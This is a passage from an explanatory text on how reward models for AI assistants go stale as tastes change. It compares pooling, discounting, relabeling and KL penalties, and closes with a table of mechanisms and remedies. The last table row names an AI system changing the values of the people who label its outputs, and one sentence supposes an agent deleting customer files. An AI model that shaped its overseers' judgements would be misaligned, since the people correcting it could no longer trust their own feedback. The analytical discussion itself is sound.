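Pooling gets repetition right and chattiness wrong. The assistant would go on making small talk that most people no longer want. Keeping 50% gets chattiness nearly right, but the evidence on repetition shrinks to 5 labels' worth out of about 20,000. A reward model that trains for a single pass would learn almost nothing from them. (A model with a separate parameter for repetition could still learn the lesson if it trained for long enough, because no newer label contradicts it.)

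Keeping 80% works as a compromise only because this example has convenient numbers. If tastes changed faster, or if the rare mistake had appeared in 50 comparisons instead of 5,000, no single rate would serve both purposes.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. If repetitive messages return, the result is a bad month before labellers see them in the next round and reject them again. If the forgotten mistake was deleting a customer's files, recovering the label by waiting for the agent to repeat it would mean more deleted files. Chattiness is easier to correct because every new batch contains plenty of evidence about it.

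A better solution is to relabel old texts, which a company can do after rewriting its guidelines. In December, it could show people 200 of the repetitive messages from February. If people still reject 95% of them, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to justify restoring full weight to the other 4,800. Relabeling does not help with payments, because there are no old texts to relabel.

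A KL penalty creates a similar conflict. Suppose the reference policy writes chatty replies 90% of the time, and the reward model has correctly learned that 60% of people now prefer terse ones. The new policy is terse 86% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, but only 20% of the time with a weight of 0.5. The stronger penalty protects more against errors in the reward model, but it also keeps the assistant closer to what people preferred in January.

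### Mechanisms and remedies compared

New labels help with every mechanism in the table below, but in the last row they cannot settle whose judgement should count.

| Mechanism | What the labels lack | Assumption that fails | Reweighting | KL penalty | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy drift within a round | Replies that the starting policy rarely wrote | Overlap, in practice | Only for small shifts | Limits the distance, not the direction | Help once training pauses to collect them |
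| Policy drift between rounds | Judgements of the next policy's replies | Overlap, in practice | Only for small shifts | Shortens each move | Help, but arrive one round late |
| New tools and environments | Actions and observations that could not occur | Overlap, structurally | No help | Does not cover new observations | Help, including labels from staged tasks |
| Longer episodes | Late steps and their consequences | Overlap, structurally after a cut-off and in practice before it | Helps if single steps can be judged separately | Slows the build-up of differences | Help if labellers see late steps and outcomes |
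| Value drift | Current judgements | Stable judgements, or overlap if the date is part of the case | Discounting helps if change is slow | Can preserve outdated behaviour | Help, including new verdicts on old texts |
| Values changed by the AI | Judgements from people with a different history of use | One judgement per case, whatever the policy | No help | No direct help | Measure the new values, but do not show which should count |
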